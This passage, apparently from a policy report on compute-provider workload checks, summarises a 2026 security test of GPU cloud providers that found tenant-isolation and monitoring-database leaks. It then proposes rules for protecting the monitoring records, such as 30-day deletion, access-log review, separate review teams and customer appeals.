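Someone may also steal the records. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful provider and a careful customer could together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers backed by a state. More recent tests suggest that security at some AI clouds is too weak to stop even most opportunistic attackers.

Between April and July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the method. The testers used each cluster much as a customer would, compared its software with public security bulletins, and checked how the provider had configured the network, storage and monitoring. They used only known weaknesses, some more than three years old.

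At some of the providers, they could see information about other tenants or break out of the software meant to contain them. In the worst case, they ran their own code in a second tenant's environment, which they also controlled. A company selling access to open models was one of the real tenants on that infrastructure, so its users' prompts were exposed too.

The monitoring failure at another provider is the most relevant to workload checks. The provider gave each tenant a dashboard of its own readings, but every dashboard drew on one shared database, and tenants' readings were separated only in the display. The access key behind the testers' dashboard gave access to the whole database. The testers found other tenants' live GPU utilisation, the traffic between their GPUs, their project names and the number of inference requests they were serving. The tenants included banks, AI research institutions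 and a national intelligence agency.

A workload classifier would collect very similar data. A competitor renting a few servers could have watched a training run without breaking into the developer's machines.

Nanos and colleagues found similar problems on the networks that connect servers. On one cluster, a standard diagnostic program listed 532 machines and other endpoints, with names that identified other customers. On another, a single key held by the provider gave full control of every server. They also criticise systems that let a provider's employees open customers' logs without permission, access that would defeat the internal separation described above.

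The tested clusters may not represent what paying customers get. One provider blamed a missing network key on its rush to hand over the test machines. On the other hand, every provider that lent a cluster knew that experts would examine it, and some still left old flaws in place. Within 90 days, all the providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the fix.

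The biggest AI developers are less exposed to other tenants because they generally rent whole bare-metal clusters and give the operator only read access to its own systems. But the provider's monitoring database sits outside those clusters. A workload check would add customers' declarations and a longer history to that database, making it more valuable to attackers. A regulator that collected logs from every provider would be an even more attractive target. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its own personnel office.

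### Rules for handling the records

A provider can reduce these risks with a few rules, which would also help a developer to prove that it took reasonable measures.

| Rule | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate team runs the check, with its own accounts and database | Sales staff, investors and model builders looking at a rival's readings | More staff and systems; a small provider may need an outside firm, which then holds a copy |
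| The provider deletes ordinary readings after 30 days | A thief reconstructing a whole training run | Nobody can re-examine old readings with a better classifier |
| The system logs every access, and someone outside the team reviews the log | Insiders browsing unnoticed | Reviewers' time, and another sensitive record, since it shows who is under investigation |
| The regulator gets a verdict in place of readings | Leaks, public-records requests and new uses at the agency | The regulator has to audit the calculation |
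| The provider tells the customer about an adverse finding and allows an appeal | False flags becoming permanent government records | Delay, and a warning to customers who are cheating |

The 30-day limit would help the developer in the example a good deal, because someone who broke in on 31 May would find readings only from May and couldn't see the stop in February. However, the provider needs a running total to check the threshold, and that total, including the first attempt, would be about 1.1×10^26 operations. The intruder could divide it by May's daily rate to get about 135 days of work, and so estimate when the developer began. The provider should store only the current total for each customer, because a series of daily totals would reveal almost as much as the deleted readings.

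If a job is in dispute, the provider could keep only that job's readings beyond the 30 days, until the appeal ends, and encrypt them with a key that the usual team can't use. The customer should get enough of those readings to check the result. An investigator's notes could record that "the customer showed that this was batch inference" without naming the product or the client.

Access logs work only if the people they record can't edit them. The reviewer should check each access against a case number and ask about any that don't match. Log reviews won't stop an authorised investigator from remembering a launch date and mentioning it to a friend. That is one reason to show the team job numbers instead of customers' names until a case requires the names.

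The rule on notifying the customer is the hardest to apply, because a customer that is hiding a run could stop it or move it within hours. The provider could delay notice for up to 30 days if an independent official agrees that telling the customer would spoil an investigation. In ordinary cases, the customer should have perhaps ten working days to respond before its name goes to the regulator. If the customer later wins an appeal, the provider should send a correction to everyone who received the finding, so it needs a list of recipients.
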